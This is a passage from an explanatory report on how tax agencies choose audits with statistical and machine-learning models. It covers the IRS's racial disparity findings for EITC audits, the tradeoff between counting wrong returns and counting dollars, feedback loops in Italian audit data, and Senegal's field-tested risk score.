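Prediction errors also contributed substantially to the gap, so changing the objective would not solve the whole problem. If the IRS had looked only for overclaimed credits, but with perfect knowledge, the gap would have been 1.08 points instead of 1.96. The simulated credit model produced a gap of 1.75, so prediction errors added about 0.7 points. The choice of objective mattered more than these errors. With perfect knowledge, switching from credits to total underreporting moved the gap by almost 2 points, to −0.89.

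Prediction errors also widened the gap in the other direction. When a model of total underreporting was used to select audits, non-Black claimants were audited at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants. With perfect knowledge of total underreporting, the ratio would have been 2.2. Better prediction would narrow the gap under either objective.

Some of the errors probably come from missing data. If a man claims his child, the IRS can look for his Social Security number in the child's birth record. Children claimed by Black taxpayers are substantially more likely than other claimed children to have records that lack information about the father, but about equally likely to have records that lack information about the mother. A father who is missing from the record looks much like someone with no connection to the child. This may be one reason the gap is so large among unmarried men with dependents,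 though the researchers did not isolate its effect. They found suggestive evidence that the IRS could reduce the gap without losing much accuracy by changing which information its models use.

Black claimants made more errors in claiming dependents, and even a perfectly accurate search for overclaimed credits would have audited them at nearly twice the rate of others. The Treasury committee overstated the evidence when it wrote that the algorithm selected Black taxpayers more often "even though there was no difference in underlying risk."

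The IRS offered the committee another explanation, that dishonest tax preparers file a disproportionate share of Black claimants' returns. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers were 26% of the EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all EITC claimants. That difference is too small to explain a threefold gap in audit rates, and the committee said it could not verify the claim. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that racial differences in preparer use substantially drove the gap.

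### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. He said the IRS was evaluating changes such as "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims."

In a second letter in September, the IRS (2023) said that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits in fiscal 2024. It had also changed how its risk score uses information about where children live. It announced pilots of two other ways to select EITC returns and promised to publish the results. Werfel later said that the IRS had developed the new risk score between 2020 and 2022. The score was therefore not entirely a response to the study.

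The IRS division that handles most EITC cases began 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a drop of 53%, while its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The drop in EITC audits would reduce the overall racial gap even if the IRS selected EITC returns exactly as before. For example, halving the 2014 audit rates would leave 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for others. The difference would also halve, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely as others to be audited.

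The pilots address selection more directly. One tests whether machine learning can find ineligible credit claims better than the Dependent Database, so it keeps the narrow objective and tries to improve the predictions. The IRS expected to start it in fiscal 2025 and have results about a year later. The other began in August 2024 and selects returns from self-employed people who claim refundable credits and may have overstated their business expenses. It only partly tests the study's main suggestion, because the audits are done by mail and cover expenses. They could catch the painter's inflated van costs but would probably miss his cash jobs. The IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025.

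The agency has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental data. TIGTA reports that this helped considerably, especially for mothers, but that gaps remain common for fathers, and more common for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Choosing a goal is difficult, however. IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their background. Equal audit rates for Black and non-Black claimants would not necessarily meet this standard, since selecting claimants by a perfect ranking of total underreporting would meet it and still lead to more audits of non-Black claimants. The standard also leaves open whether noncompliance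 means overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax, and the direction of the gap depends on which definition is used.

Staff cuts have since reduced auditing in general. New audits of individual returns fell 30% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. That figure does not separate out EITC claimants. The credit was still part of 22.2 million refunds in fiscal 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Provides Year in Review in 2025 Data Book*. The old pattern seems to have survived in some form. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported in September that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited.

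The pressure to audit credits may also return. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. A rising error rate has previously led Congress and the watchdogs to ask for more EITC audits. It is too early to attribute the increase to the cut in EITC audits, because the IRS estimates such rates from random audits that take years to complete.

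## Counting wrong returns or counting dollars: two success measures at the IRS

The simulations of low-income audits ranked returns by dollars of either overclaimed credits or total underreported tax. An agency can instead try to find as many incorrect returns as possible, whatever the size of the errors. This keeps the no-change rate low and spares people who filed correctly an audit, but it can select very different taxpayers than ranking by dollars would.

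Suppose a waiter's return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error, and a contractor's return has a 20% chance of containing a $20,000 error. The expected adjustment is the probability of an error multiplied by its size:

waiter: 0.9 × $500 = $450

contractor: 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000

A classification model ranks the waiter first because it predicts whether a return is wrong, while a regression model ranks the contractor first because it predicts the size of the adjustment. Both rankings are correct for what each model predicts. If the agency audits 100 such waiters, it will find about 90 errors totaling $45,000, with a no-change rate of 10%. If it audits 100 such contractors, it will find about 20 errors totaling $400,000, with a no-change rate of 80%. A manager whose superiors watch the no-change rate will prefer to audit the waiters.

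### Testing both measures on random audits

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using the same random audits from 2010 to 2014 as the study of racial disparities. They fitted models to three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, weighting each return to represent the whole population. A return counted as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200. Each model ranked the test returns, and the researchers treated the top 0.644% as audited, matching the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million audits a year.

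One of the classification models used linear discriminant analysis, the method behind DIF. The others used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Both methods are more flexible, and the researchers also built regression versions of them. The table gives annual figures. Its last column shows how many of the selected returns a model with perfect knowledge of the adjustments would also have picked.

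| Model | What it predicts | Tax detected | No-change rate | Examiner cost | Overlap with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether the return is wrong | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | 9% |
| Random forest | Whether the return is wrong | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | Whether the return is wrong | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion | 0% |
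| Random forest | Size of the adjustment | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | 23% |
| Gradient boosting | Size of the adjustment | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion | 22% |
| Perfect knowledge | Size of the adjustment | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion | 100% |

The flexible classification models were much better than discriminant analysis at finding incorrect returns, but they detected less tax. Switching the random forest from classification to regression more than tripled the tax detected, but it also added about 220,000 audits a year of people whose returns were correct or nearly so. The gain was roughly $32,000 in detected tax for each of these extra audits. That seems worthwhile for the Treasury, though the people audited don't benefit.

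The last row shows that the conflict comes from uncertainty. An agency that knew every adjustment in advance could pursue the largest ones without auditing anyone who had filed correctly. Better predictions of large errors would therefore ease the conflict, but better predictions of whether a return contains any error could make it worse.

### Why the better classifier avoided high earners

The random forest classifier selected almost only people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth. Gradient boosting also concentrated on middle incomes. The regression models selected people for audit more often as their incomes rose, much as a model with perfect information would.

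This happens even though the random audits show that high earners are more likely to have errors on their returns, because with so few audits available, only the most confident predictions matter. Suppose half of 1,000 high earners have made errors, and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, so it gives each a 50% chance. Among 1,000 middle earners, it gives 50 people a 97% chance and the others 30%. The middle earners have fewer errors on average, but an agency with 50 audits would audit only people from that group. Black and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in other kinds of enforcement, such as when authorities choose between blue-collar and white-collar crime.

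Discriminant analysis selected more high earners than the flexible classifiers did, probably because it is worse at picking out small groups with near-certain errors. In 2014 the IRS audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than almost any other income group up to $1 million. Discriminant analysis did not reproduce this pattern, so the researchers suspect the pattern came from other policy and modeling choices. Their suspicion fits the evidence about the separate program for checking credits.

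The researchers tested a compromise that kept the random forest classifier but ignored small errors. Raising the threshold from $200 to $1,000 made little difference to who was selected, and a threshold of $5,000 increased the focus on lower incomes. A likely reason is that a false claim for several children can exceed $5,000 but seldom reaches $10,000. The audits shifted to high earners only when the threshold was $10,000. The model then detected about $10 billion, roughly as much as the regression models, but its no-change rate was 64%. That figure may exaggerate the burden on honest people, because the paper counts any audit that finds less than the threshold as no-change, even one that finds $9,000.

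These results do not show how much the IRS would gain by replacing DIF. The researchers had no access to the real formula, which partly accounts for the size of errors, unlike a model with a $200 threshold. The random audits also miss much of the evasion by the highest earners, so even the regression models probably rank some of them too low.

### What fairness constraints did

Black and colleagues also tested whether standard methods from research on algorithmic fairness could correct the classifier's focus on the middle. They divided taxpayers into ten equal groups by income and retrained the random forest under three different constraints:

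| Constraint across income groups | Tax detected | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Equal audit rates | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Equal audit rates among people with errors | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equal audit rates among people with errors, and among people without them | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |

The two strictest constraints moved some audits toward higher incomes, but still left the highest earners under-audited and reduced the detected tax by more than half. Even the model trained for equal audit rates did not achieve them, because the training method applied the constraints to predictions about all returns, while only the 0.644% with the highest scores were audited. A model can predict errors equally often among rich and poor taxpayers even if its most confident predictions are all about the poor.

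The researchers then required each income group's audit rate in the final list of audits to be at least as high as that of the group below. This reduced detected tax by only $50 million. However, auditing the top seven groups at exactly the same rate satisfied the rule with the least loss of detected tax, so high earners faced the lowest rate it allowed. Within each group, the model still selected the people most likely to have made an error of any size, and only 1% of its choices matched those made with perfect knowledge. The regression models had no fairness constraint, but they came much closer to the pattern the researchers wanted and detected over three times as much tax.

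### Adding the cost of the audit

Regression is less appealing when the budget is a sum of money instead of a number of audits. If a letter to the waiter costs $25 and an examination of the contractor costs $400, the expected adjustment per dollar spent is $18 for the waiter and $10 for the contractor, so the waiter ranks first again even though the agency is now counting dollars.

In the IRS data, audits of people in the top tenth by income cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Black and colleagues gave each model a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time in an average year. When they took returns from the top of each ranking until the money ran out, the regression forest's audits detected $2.2 billion and the classification forest's detected $3.7 billion. When they ranked returns by predicted benefit per dollar of cost, the regression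 forest's audits detected $21.1 billion. But almost all of the audits were then of people with low incomes, whichever model made the predictions.

The $21.1 billion is probably much too high. The researchers took the adjustments from line-by-line research audits but the costs from ordinary audits, many of which are letters about one or two items. A $25 letter would not uncover everything that a full examination does. The approach also requires so many letters that the simulated agency must have audited more people than the IRS did. With perfect knowledge, the approach would detect $41.0 billion, more than the $29.4 billion that the 1.1 million most productive audits could find.

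The low cost of EITC mail audits also depends on the IRS deciding cases without an adequate reply from the claimant. Black and colleagues cite a 2018 study by John Guyton and colleagues, who found that up to 75% of these audits ended against the claimant because of undeliverable mail, no reply or an insufficient one. If the IRS examined those cases properly, it would spend more and make fewer adjustments.

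### A pilot that improved one measure and worsened the other

The IRS has faced the same conflict with a new model for selecting individual returns, which it began developing around January 2020. In pilot tests, the model seemed likely to produce more assessed tax per hour of examination, but also a higher no-change rate. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that, because of these mixed results, managers had not decided whether to deploy it.

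Their hesitation is understandable. In February 2024 the IRS commissioner had told Congress that the agency's AI tools could reduce no-change audits, but this one would increase them. A previous Treasury secretary had also ordered the IRS not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households earning less than $400,000, which would limit which returns the model could select. To decide, managers would have to say how much additional tax justifies auditing one more person who filed correctly, and they can't determine that from either performance measure.

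The IRS model in the pilot scores returns by how far their entries differ from the values it predicts. It is not trained on the amounts that examiners found in the past, so the pilot does not directly replicate the academic study.

### Models that look for unusual returns

The IRS began work on this type of model for individual returns in 2017. The model is unsupervised, meaning that its training data do not include the right answers. It estimates each line of a return from the other lines and compares the estimate with what the taxpayer reported. Larger differences produce higher risk scores.

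For individuals, the deployed version suggests three issues on each return that DIF has already selected, and examiners may ignore or add to them. A model for corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million has a larger role, and since March 2021 the IRS has used it to help find cases for training new examiners. It replaced an older formula for this purpose after nearly half of the audits in that formula's program between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 ended without a change. Staff review the flagged returns without seeing the scores, so the scores should not sway their judgment.

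The IRS also built a model for the largest partnerships, combining a search for anomalies with advice from its specialists. For tax year 2021 it identified 1,617 potential large partnerships and, by April 2024, had selected 82 high-risk returns for audit. These partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion.

The IRS has good reasons to use unsupervised models here. It audited only about 0.1% of partnerships with more than $10 million in assets for tax year 2019, so it has few past results to learn from. Because unsupervised models don't need audit results, they can also use the latest returns without waiting years for complex audits to finish, and they avoid the feedback loop from past selections.

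The drawback is that widespread evasion looks normal. The house painter made $80,000 but reported $45,000. If most painters with similar expenses do the same, the model will predict about $45,000 and won't flag his return. An honest painter who reports $80,000 will look more unusual. The pilot model for individuals is built on the assumption that people who cheat understate income or overstate expenses, so it need not flag the honest painter, but that assumption doesn't help it find the painters who underreport. Random audits would reveal the problem, because examiners would compare the returns with the painters' records instead of with other returns.

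### Whether the new models beat the old methods

TIGTA found no established process for comparing the deployed models with earlier methods, though the IRS had done some testing before deployment. It ran controlled pilots of the models for individual taxpayers but tested the corporate model only on past audits. It did not pilot the partnership model. After deployment, the division responsible for corporations had no separate results for audits that came from its model, and none of the 82 partnership audits had produced results yet.

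Because of the selective labels problem, past audits are a weak test of a model meant to find new kinds of evasion. A fairer test would randomly assign audits to the old or new method and compare the results. The IRS would still have to choose a measure in advance, since a model can raise assessed tax while worsening the no-change rate.

TIGTA suggested some checks that would take fewer resources. The IRS could drop suggested issues that seldom lead to an adjustment, and train the model on productive issues that examiners added. The second check is particularly useful because it can reveal issues the model missed. For partnerships, the agency was already reviewing a sample of returns the model had rated as having no risk. Managers agreed to monitor all deployed models if staffing allowed.

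GAO found similar gaps across the agency in March 2026. The IRS had listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 by June 2025. Of the 126, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most produced a risk score or recommendation for an official, who decided whether to pursue the case. For more than a quarter of the 126 entries, the IRS did not explain how it would benefit. GAO recommended that the IRS set performance metrics and require reports on outcomes, and the agency agreed.

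Staff cuts make this harder. The team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three quarters of its members in 2025. An official told GAO that the agency might never deploy one model for prioritizing audits, because the program might no longer have the staff to carry them out. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported in October that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people during the year but that its headcount had barely changed.

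The written rules have become stricter. Under a policy that the IRS (2026) issued in February, AI that influences whom the agency audits is presumed to be "high-impact." The agency must test such systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using them if it cannot control the risks. But an official can decide that a system is not high-impact if its output is not a "principal basis" for the audit decision. Since a person usually reviews the score, officials could try to use this exception for many selection models, though they would have to record their reasons and submit them for review.

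As of September, TIGTA had found testing documents for only one of the five high-impact AI uses it examined, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November.

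### Palantir and the search for high-value cases

The IRS has also hired Palantir, a data-analytics company, to work on the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP). According to FindLaw, a legal information site, SNAP is a pilot meant to identify the highest-value cases for audit. Money (2026) reported that the IRS had paid Palantir $1.8 million under a case-selection contract to test three AI models. The agency was using more than 100 systems and 700 methods to find valuable cases, which is an obvious argument for combining them.

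In May, Money wrote that it was unclear whether the partnership would continue. Contract records suggest that it did, at least for a while. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a January 2025 order for SNAP that ran until that September and was worth up to about $11.8 million. The IRS placed another order in March 2026, worth up to about $2.25 million.

SNAP is separate from the Palantir platform that IRS criminal investigators have used since 2018 to combine government databases (The Intercept, April 2026). *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) describes another separate tool, which the IRS is testing for routine work on cases it has already flagged as possible fraud.

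The effect of a tool like SNAP will depend heavily on how the IRS defines a high-value case. If value means the expected adjustment, the contractor ranks above the waiter. If it means the expected adjustment per dollar of examiner time, the waiter can rank first, and the same software would again direct audits toward people with low incomes.

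## Italy: learning from audits that inspectors chose

The IRS can test its models against audits of randomly chosen returns. An agency that has only operational audits must learn from returns its inspectors already suspected, which can create a feedback loop. Economists working with Italian data found a partial solution, described below after a small example of how such a loop works.

Suppose 30% of plumbers' returns and 30% of electricians' returns are wrong, but the agency doesn't know this. It starts by auditing 20 returns from each trade. On average it would find six wrong returns in each, but by chance it finds seven among the plumbers and five among the electricians. From then on, it uses all 100 of its yearly audits on the trade with the higher estimated error rate.

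| | Plumbers: wrong returns / audits | Estimate | Electricians: wrong returns / audits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 / 20 | 35% | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| After 1 year | 37 / 120 | 31% | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| After 10 years | 307 / 1,020 | 30% | 5 / 20 | 25% |

After ten years, the agency knows the plumbers' error rate almost exactly. It finds about as many errors as it expects, so a manager would see no sign of trouble. But its estimate for electricians is still wrong, because only auditing electricians could change it.

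If the error rates are equal, the agency finds no fewer errors than it otherwise would, although plumbers bear every audit. But if the electricians' true rate were 40%, a first sample of 20 would still contain five or fewer wrong returns about one time in eight. The agency would then miss ten extra errors a year and could not tell from its records.

Only underestimates persist in this way, so the lasting mistakes are about people the agency wrongly trusts. If the agency had started with an estimate of 32% for electricians, a year of auditing plumbers would have lowered the plumbers' figure to 31%, and the agency would then have audited electricians instead.

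### Why the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed a similar loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, a police officer visits one of two neighborhoods each day. An urn holds red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B, and the color of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color goes in too.

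If the neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the officer's visits settle into a stable split that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each color at the start, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the final split doesn't show that the crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. Let *n* be the number of balls for a neighborhood and λ the chance that a visit there uncovers a crime. The expected share of new balls that go to B is

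λ_B n_B / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B)

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B receives about 52% of the new balls when it has half of the existing ones, and about 62% when it has 60%. B's share of new balls is always slightly larger than its current share, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B. A sensible allocation would send about 52% of visits there.

Their correction is to discard some of the records from places the police visit often. If 90 of 100 visits go to neighborhood A and 10 go to neighborhood B, and both have a crime rate of 10%, the police will discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. The system then drops each record from A with a probability of 90% and each from B with a probability of 10%. On average, 0.9 records remain from each neighborhood, which reflects their equal crime rates. Weighting each record by the inverse of the chance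 of a visit has the same effect without discarding data.

The researchers tested this in simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated true crime rates, 56.7% of the police sent to the two areas with the most recorded incidents should have gone to the first. With the uncorrected urn, all of them went there, while with the corrected one the share settled near 56.7%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the favorable assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere. Tips about tax evaders would probably also reduce a tax agency's error without removing it.

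To apply the correction to tax audits, an agency must know how likely each return was to be audited, and that probability must be above zero. The urn meets both requirements, since the officer always has some chance of visiting either neighborhood. The agency in the example never audits electricians, so it has no records of them to reweight. When inspectors choose returns by judgment, nobody knows the probabilities.

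### What the Italian data contain

In *Refining public policies with machine learning* (2025), Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues studied all Italian sole proprietors, using about 19 million tax returns for 2007–2012 and the results of 257,701 audits. The Italian Revenue Agency audits only about 2% of these returns. Its 288 local offices choose which ones to audit, by criteria the researchers did not know.

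The researchers trained random forests on 80% of the audited taxpayers from 2007–2009 and tested them on the other 20%. The forests used about 250 variables, including income, turnover, costs, location and line of business. One forest predicted detected evasion. Another predicted recovered evasion, which the researchers set equal to the detected amount if the taxpayer paid in full and on time, and to zero otherwise. This measure understates what the agency eventually collects because it excludes late and partial payments.

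In their 2023 working paper, Battaglini and colleagues report that audits detected an average of €14,520 but recovered only €3,436. The median amount detected was €1,914, so a small number of large cases account for much of the total. According to the published study, about 7% of audited taxpayers appeal, and another 37% neither pay nor appeal by the deadline.

The forests explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion and 8% of the variation in recovered evasion, so their predictions for individual taxpayers were often far off. But when the researchers sorted the test returns by predicted evasion, the average prediction at each level was close to the average that audits had found. A model that is accurate on average can still be useful to an agency choosing thousands of returns.

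### Replacing the weakest audits

Researchers can fairly easily check whether a model identifies audits that weren't worth doing, because the results of those audits are known. Dropping the 10% of audits with the lowest predictions would have lost only 3.1% of detected evasion, or 2.8% of recovered evasion if the model ranked audits by recovery. Officials put the cost of an audit at around €1,700. The 9% of audits with the lowest predicted recovery brought in an average of about €1,045 each, and four fifths of them brought in nothing. Dropping them would have saved about €1.3 million a year net, which is small for a national tax agency. The agency would gain more by using the time for better audits.

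To measure those gains, the researchers had to know what other returns would have yielded. They used late audits to find out. The agency has five years to audit a return, and inspectors audit a few returns in the fourth or fifth year that they hadn't audited by the end of the third. The return doesn't change in the meantime, so a late audit shows what inspectors would probably have found if they had chosen that return earlier.

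Suppose an office audited 20 returns from 2008 within three years and five others later. The researchers would swap the two early audits with the lowest predictions for the two late ones with the highest. They would use the model's predictions only to make this swap, then compare what the original and revised sets of audits actually found.

They also tried two other replacements. One was an average audit from the same office. The other was the return with the highest prediction among all those available, including returns that nobody ever audited. For those unaudited returns, they had to use the model's prediction as the result. The table shows the effect of each replacement when the agency drops the weakest 10% of early audits.

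| Replacement | Detected evasion | Recovered evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Late audits with the highest predictions | +39% | +29% |
| Any available returns with the highest predictions | +83% | +65% |

The second row requires the fewest assumptions about the model, which only has to recognize bad audits. The new audits add roughly 10% to the total, while the audits they replace contributed about 3%. The new audits would make up that loss by detecting only about 31% as much as an average audit, so the agency would gain even if they were well below average.

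The 39% gain in the third row required the replacements to detect more than four times as much evasion as an average audit. That gain equals €175 million a year in detected evasion, and the 29% gain in recovery equals €28 million. A simple linear regression achieved gains of 31% and 26%, so most of the improvement does not require a sophisticated model. Swapping returns across the whole country instead of within each office would have raised the gain in detection to 50%.

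About half of the gain came from changing the kinds of people audited. When the researchers allowed replacements only within the same income group, or only within the same business sector, detected evasion rose by 18%.

### Detected against recovered evasion

Italian law requires the tax agency to pursue the highest possible level of compliance. Agency officials confirmed to Battaglini and colleagues that in practice this means maximizing both detected and recovered evasion. These goals conflict because people found to owe large amounts are much less likely to pay. The correlation between predicted detected evasion and predicted recovered evasion was only 0.55.

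When the model ranked returns by detected evasion, replacing 10% of audits raised detection by 39% and recovery by 10%. When it ranked them by recovered evasion, detection rose by 8% and recovery by 29%. The tradeoff is roughly symmetric in percentages, as the researchers say, but not in euros. The reported gains imply that the original audits detected around €450 million a year and recovered a little under €100 million. Switching from detection to recovery would therefore reduce assessments by about €140 million and increase collections by about €18 million.

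Ranking returns by detected evasion rather than recovered evasion also changes who gets audited. In the working paper, 57% of audited taxpayers in construction and manufacturing did not pay what they owed on time, compared with 21% in health, education and recreation. Replacing a fifth of the audits using the detection ranking raised the share in construction and manufacturing from 24% to 29%, while using the recovery ranking lowered it from 24% to 21%. The average taxable income of those audited was €26,370 originally, €36,199 under the detection ranking and €47,256 under the recovery ranking.

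The published study also combines the two goals in a single score:

score = α × predicted detected evasion + (1 − α) × predicted recovered evasion

A detected euro adds one to this score if it is paid and α if it is not, so α is the value the agency places on an unpaid assessment. Suppose the house painter owes €10,000 and can pay only €4,000. All €10,000 counts as unpaid because he hasn't paid in full. A café owner owes €3,000 and pays it all. The painter ranks higher than the café owner only if α is above 0.3.

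An agency has reason to set α low if it needs money this year or wants to avoid the long disputes that unpaid assessments lead to. But a low α means fewer audits of people who hide their assets or spend the money before an inspector arrives, which rewards them for doing so.

### Can late audits stand in for unaudited returns?

The estimate of 39% depends on returns that inspectors eventually chose. Battaglini and colleagues checked whether late audits resemble early ones. Inspectors audited returns with higher turnover and income sooner, but among returns with similar predictions, early and late audits found similar amounts of evasion. Officials also said their criteria did not depend on how long ago someone had filed. This is good evidence that the agency was not saving its best cases for later.

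However, the comparison does not show that late-audited returns resemble unaudited ones, because inspectors chose both the early and the late audits. If inspectors use information that is missing from the data, the two audited groups could resemble each other but still differ from unaudited returns.

There is some evidence that inspectors used information from outside the return they were auditing. In *The Optimal Number of Tax Audits*, Spinelli, Berta and Santoro (2022) used machine learning to infer how Italy selected taxpayers in 2010 and 2011. They found that it audited people whose reports had departed from the business cycle between the year of the return and the year of the audit. For example, two painters might file identical returns for 2008. One then reports a collapse in income while other painters are doing well, and an inspector audits his 2008 return and finds €30,000 of evasion.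 The other reports nothing unusual and is never audited. A model given only the 2008 returns must assign both painters the same score, and it can learn only from the first painter's result.

The working paper reports a more direct comparison, in which the researchers drew random samples of unaudited returns, each as large as the pool of late audits, and took replacements from them. These replacements produced smaller predicted gains than replacements from the late audits. The researchers concluded that inspectors had picked moderately better returns than average, even judging only by the data available to the model. The 83% gain therefore came from having so many unaudited returns to choose from. It also relies on the highest predictions in that group, which no one has checked for accuracy.

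Another problem with treating the €175 million as additional revenue is that the agency did audit the late returns, so it found that evasion anyway, a year or more after it could have. Finding it sooner is useful because some businesses close in the meantime. But moving those audits forward would have freed time in the fourth and fifth years, and the lasting gain would depend on what the agency found in other returns, for which there are no audit results. The 39% is better read as a measure of how well the model ranks cases that inspectors considered worth auditing at some point.

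Audits that inspectors chose provide little information about the remaining returns. If inspectors audit 2% of returns and find evasion in three quarters of those audited, the share of all returns with evasion could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%. Narrowing that range requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how to evaluate an algorithm when a decision-maker had information that the algorithm lacks. In that case, the data support only a range of answers. An exact answer requires that selection be unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the recorded variables, and that every kind of case have some chance of selection.

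Neither condition is safe to assume here. If inspectors never audit a certain kind of business, the forest will still give it a score, but the score will be an average of audit results from businesses that look similar on paper. The forest also can't predict evasion larger than anything in its training data.

### What happens when the model starts choosing

Battaglini and colleagues argue that the agency should keep updating its model as taxpayers change their behavior. Like TIGTA's similar advice to the IRS, this could recreate the feedback loop if the new data come only from audits that the model selected. Because 288 offices made their own choices, the study's training data included many returns that a central model would have skipped. If every office adopted the same ranking, that variety would shrink. The same model would also have chosen the late audits, so they would no longer be an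 independent check.

Italy's finance ministry says the tax agency increasingly concentrates on taxpayers with high risk indicators, partly by using advanced data analysis, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The fight against the black economy*. Choosing some audits at random would keep the training data varied.

Researchers elsewhere have avoided the problem by starting with random audits. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, predicted corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. They estimate that audits guided by their model could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. Random selection is an easier benchmark to beat than the one in Italy, where the model was compared with inspectors who were already trying to find evasion.

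Pakistan offers a closer comparison. It assigned its income tax audits completely at random in some years and targeted some or all of them in others. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2026) used the random years to model what an audit recovers, how it changes later tax payments and what it costs, then applied their models to other years. The actual program lost about $1,700 per audit, while they expect their selection to gain about $2,800. They also found that choosing audits for their long-run effect on tax payments worked better than choosing them for immediate recovery.

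The Italian forests predicted only the result of the audit itself, so they could not be used for that last comparison. Spinelli, Berta and Santoro later matched audited Italian sole proprietors and other self-employed people with similar unaudited ones and followed what they reported afterwards (*Which tax audits should be increased?*, 2025). Audits had a positive short-run effect, almost entirely because people claimed lower costs. The matching relies on the selection criteria the researchers could infer, so a hidden reason for an audit could bias this result as well.

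## Senegal and India: selection algorithms tested in the field

The Italian study only simulated replacing weak audits, using results from audits that inspectors had already carried out. An agency that adopts a selection algorithm also needs inspectors to open the cases and officials to act on the findings. Experiments in Senegal and India tested the whole process, and neither algorithm measurably improved enforcement.

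### A risk score that inspectors could understand

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all audits themselves. They tended to avoid small firms and firms they had audited recently, but followed no formula. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe a risk score they developed with the tax administration to choose some of the audits.

The score combines two kinds of indicators. A discrepancy indicator compares a firm's tax returns with records from other sources, such as customs, its trading partners or government bodies that paid it. For example, a firm might report sales of 100 million CFA francs (about $180,000) when the government alone paid it 150 million. An anomaly indicator compares a firm with others of similar size in the same sector, and might flag an unusually low profit margin. The last version of the score used four discrepancy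 indicators and six anomaly indicators.

A firm receives one to ten points for a discrepancy, depending on its size, and one point for an anomaly that puts it in the most extreme tenth of its group. Each indicator also has a weight, so the score for one year is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

where each *p* is the number of points and each *w* is a weight. Suppose discrepancies have a weight of 2 and anomalies a weight of 1. A firm with an eight-point discrepancy and two anomalies then scores 2 × 8 + 1 + 1 = 18. The final score adds up four years, with slightly more weight on recent ones. Discrepancies count for more because a low profit margin may only mean that a firm had a bad year or poor managers.

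The researchers set the weights by judgment because they wanted inspectors to see why the score had flagged a firm, and because Senegal had few digitized audit results that could train a model. An early random forest predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators did. A score that doesn't learn from past audits avoids the feedback loop, but its designers have less evidence that high-scoring firms evade more. The score works best with outside records, which existed for only about 28% of taxpayers.

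### Half of the audit program

In a Senegalese desk audit, one inspector checks a firm's returns from the office, often without the firm knowing. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep requesting information for up to a year. Inspectors first proposed their own cases without seeing the algorithm's choices. The researchers then selected roughly as many firms in each tax office, taking those the algorithm scored highest. They also chose about a tenth of the planned desk audits at random. A committee reviewed all the choices and removed some recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies.

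This design compares two lists of firms, each made up of one method's top choices. The difference in average results estimates what the agency would gain or lose by replacing one list with the other. That difference also reflects any difference in how inspectors treated firms on the two lists.

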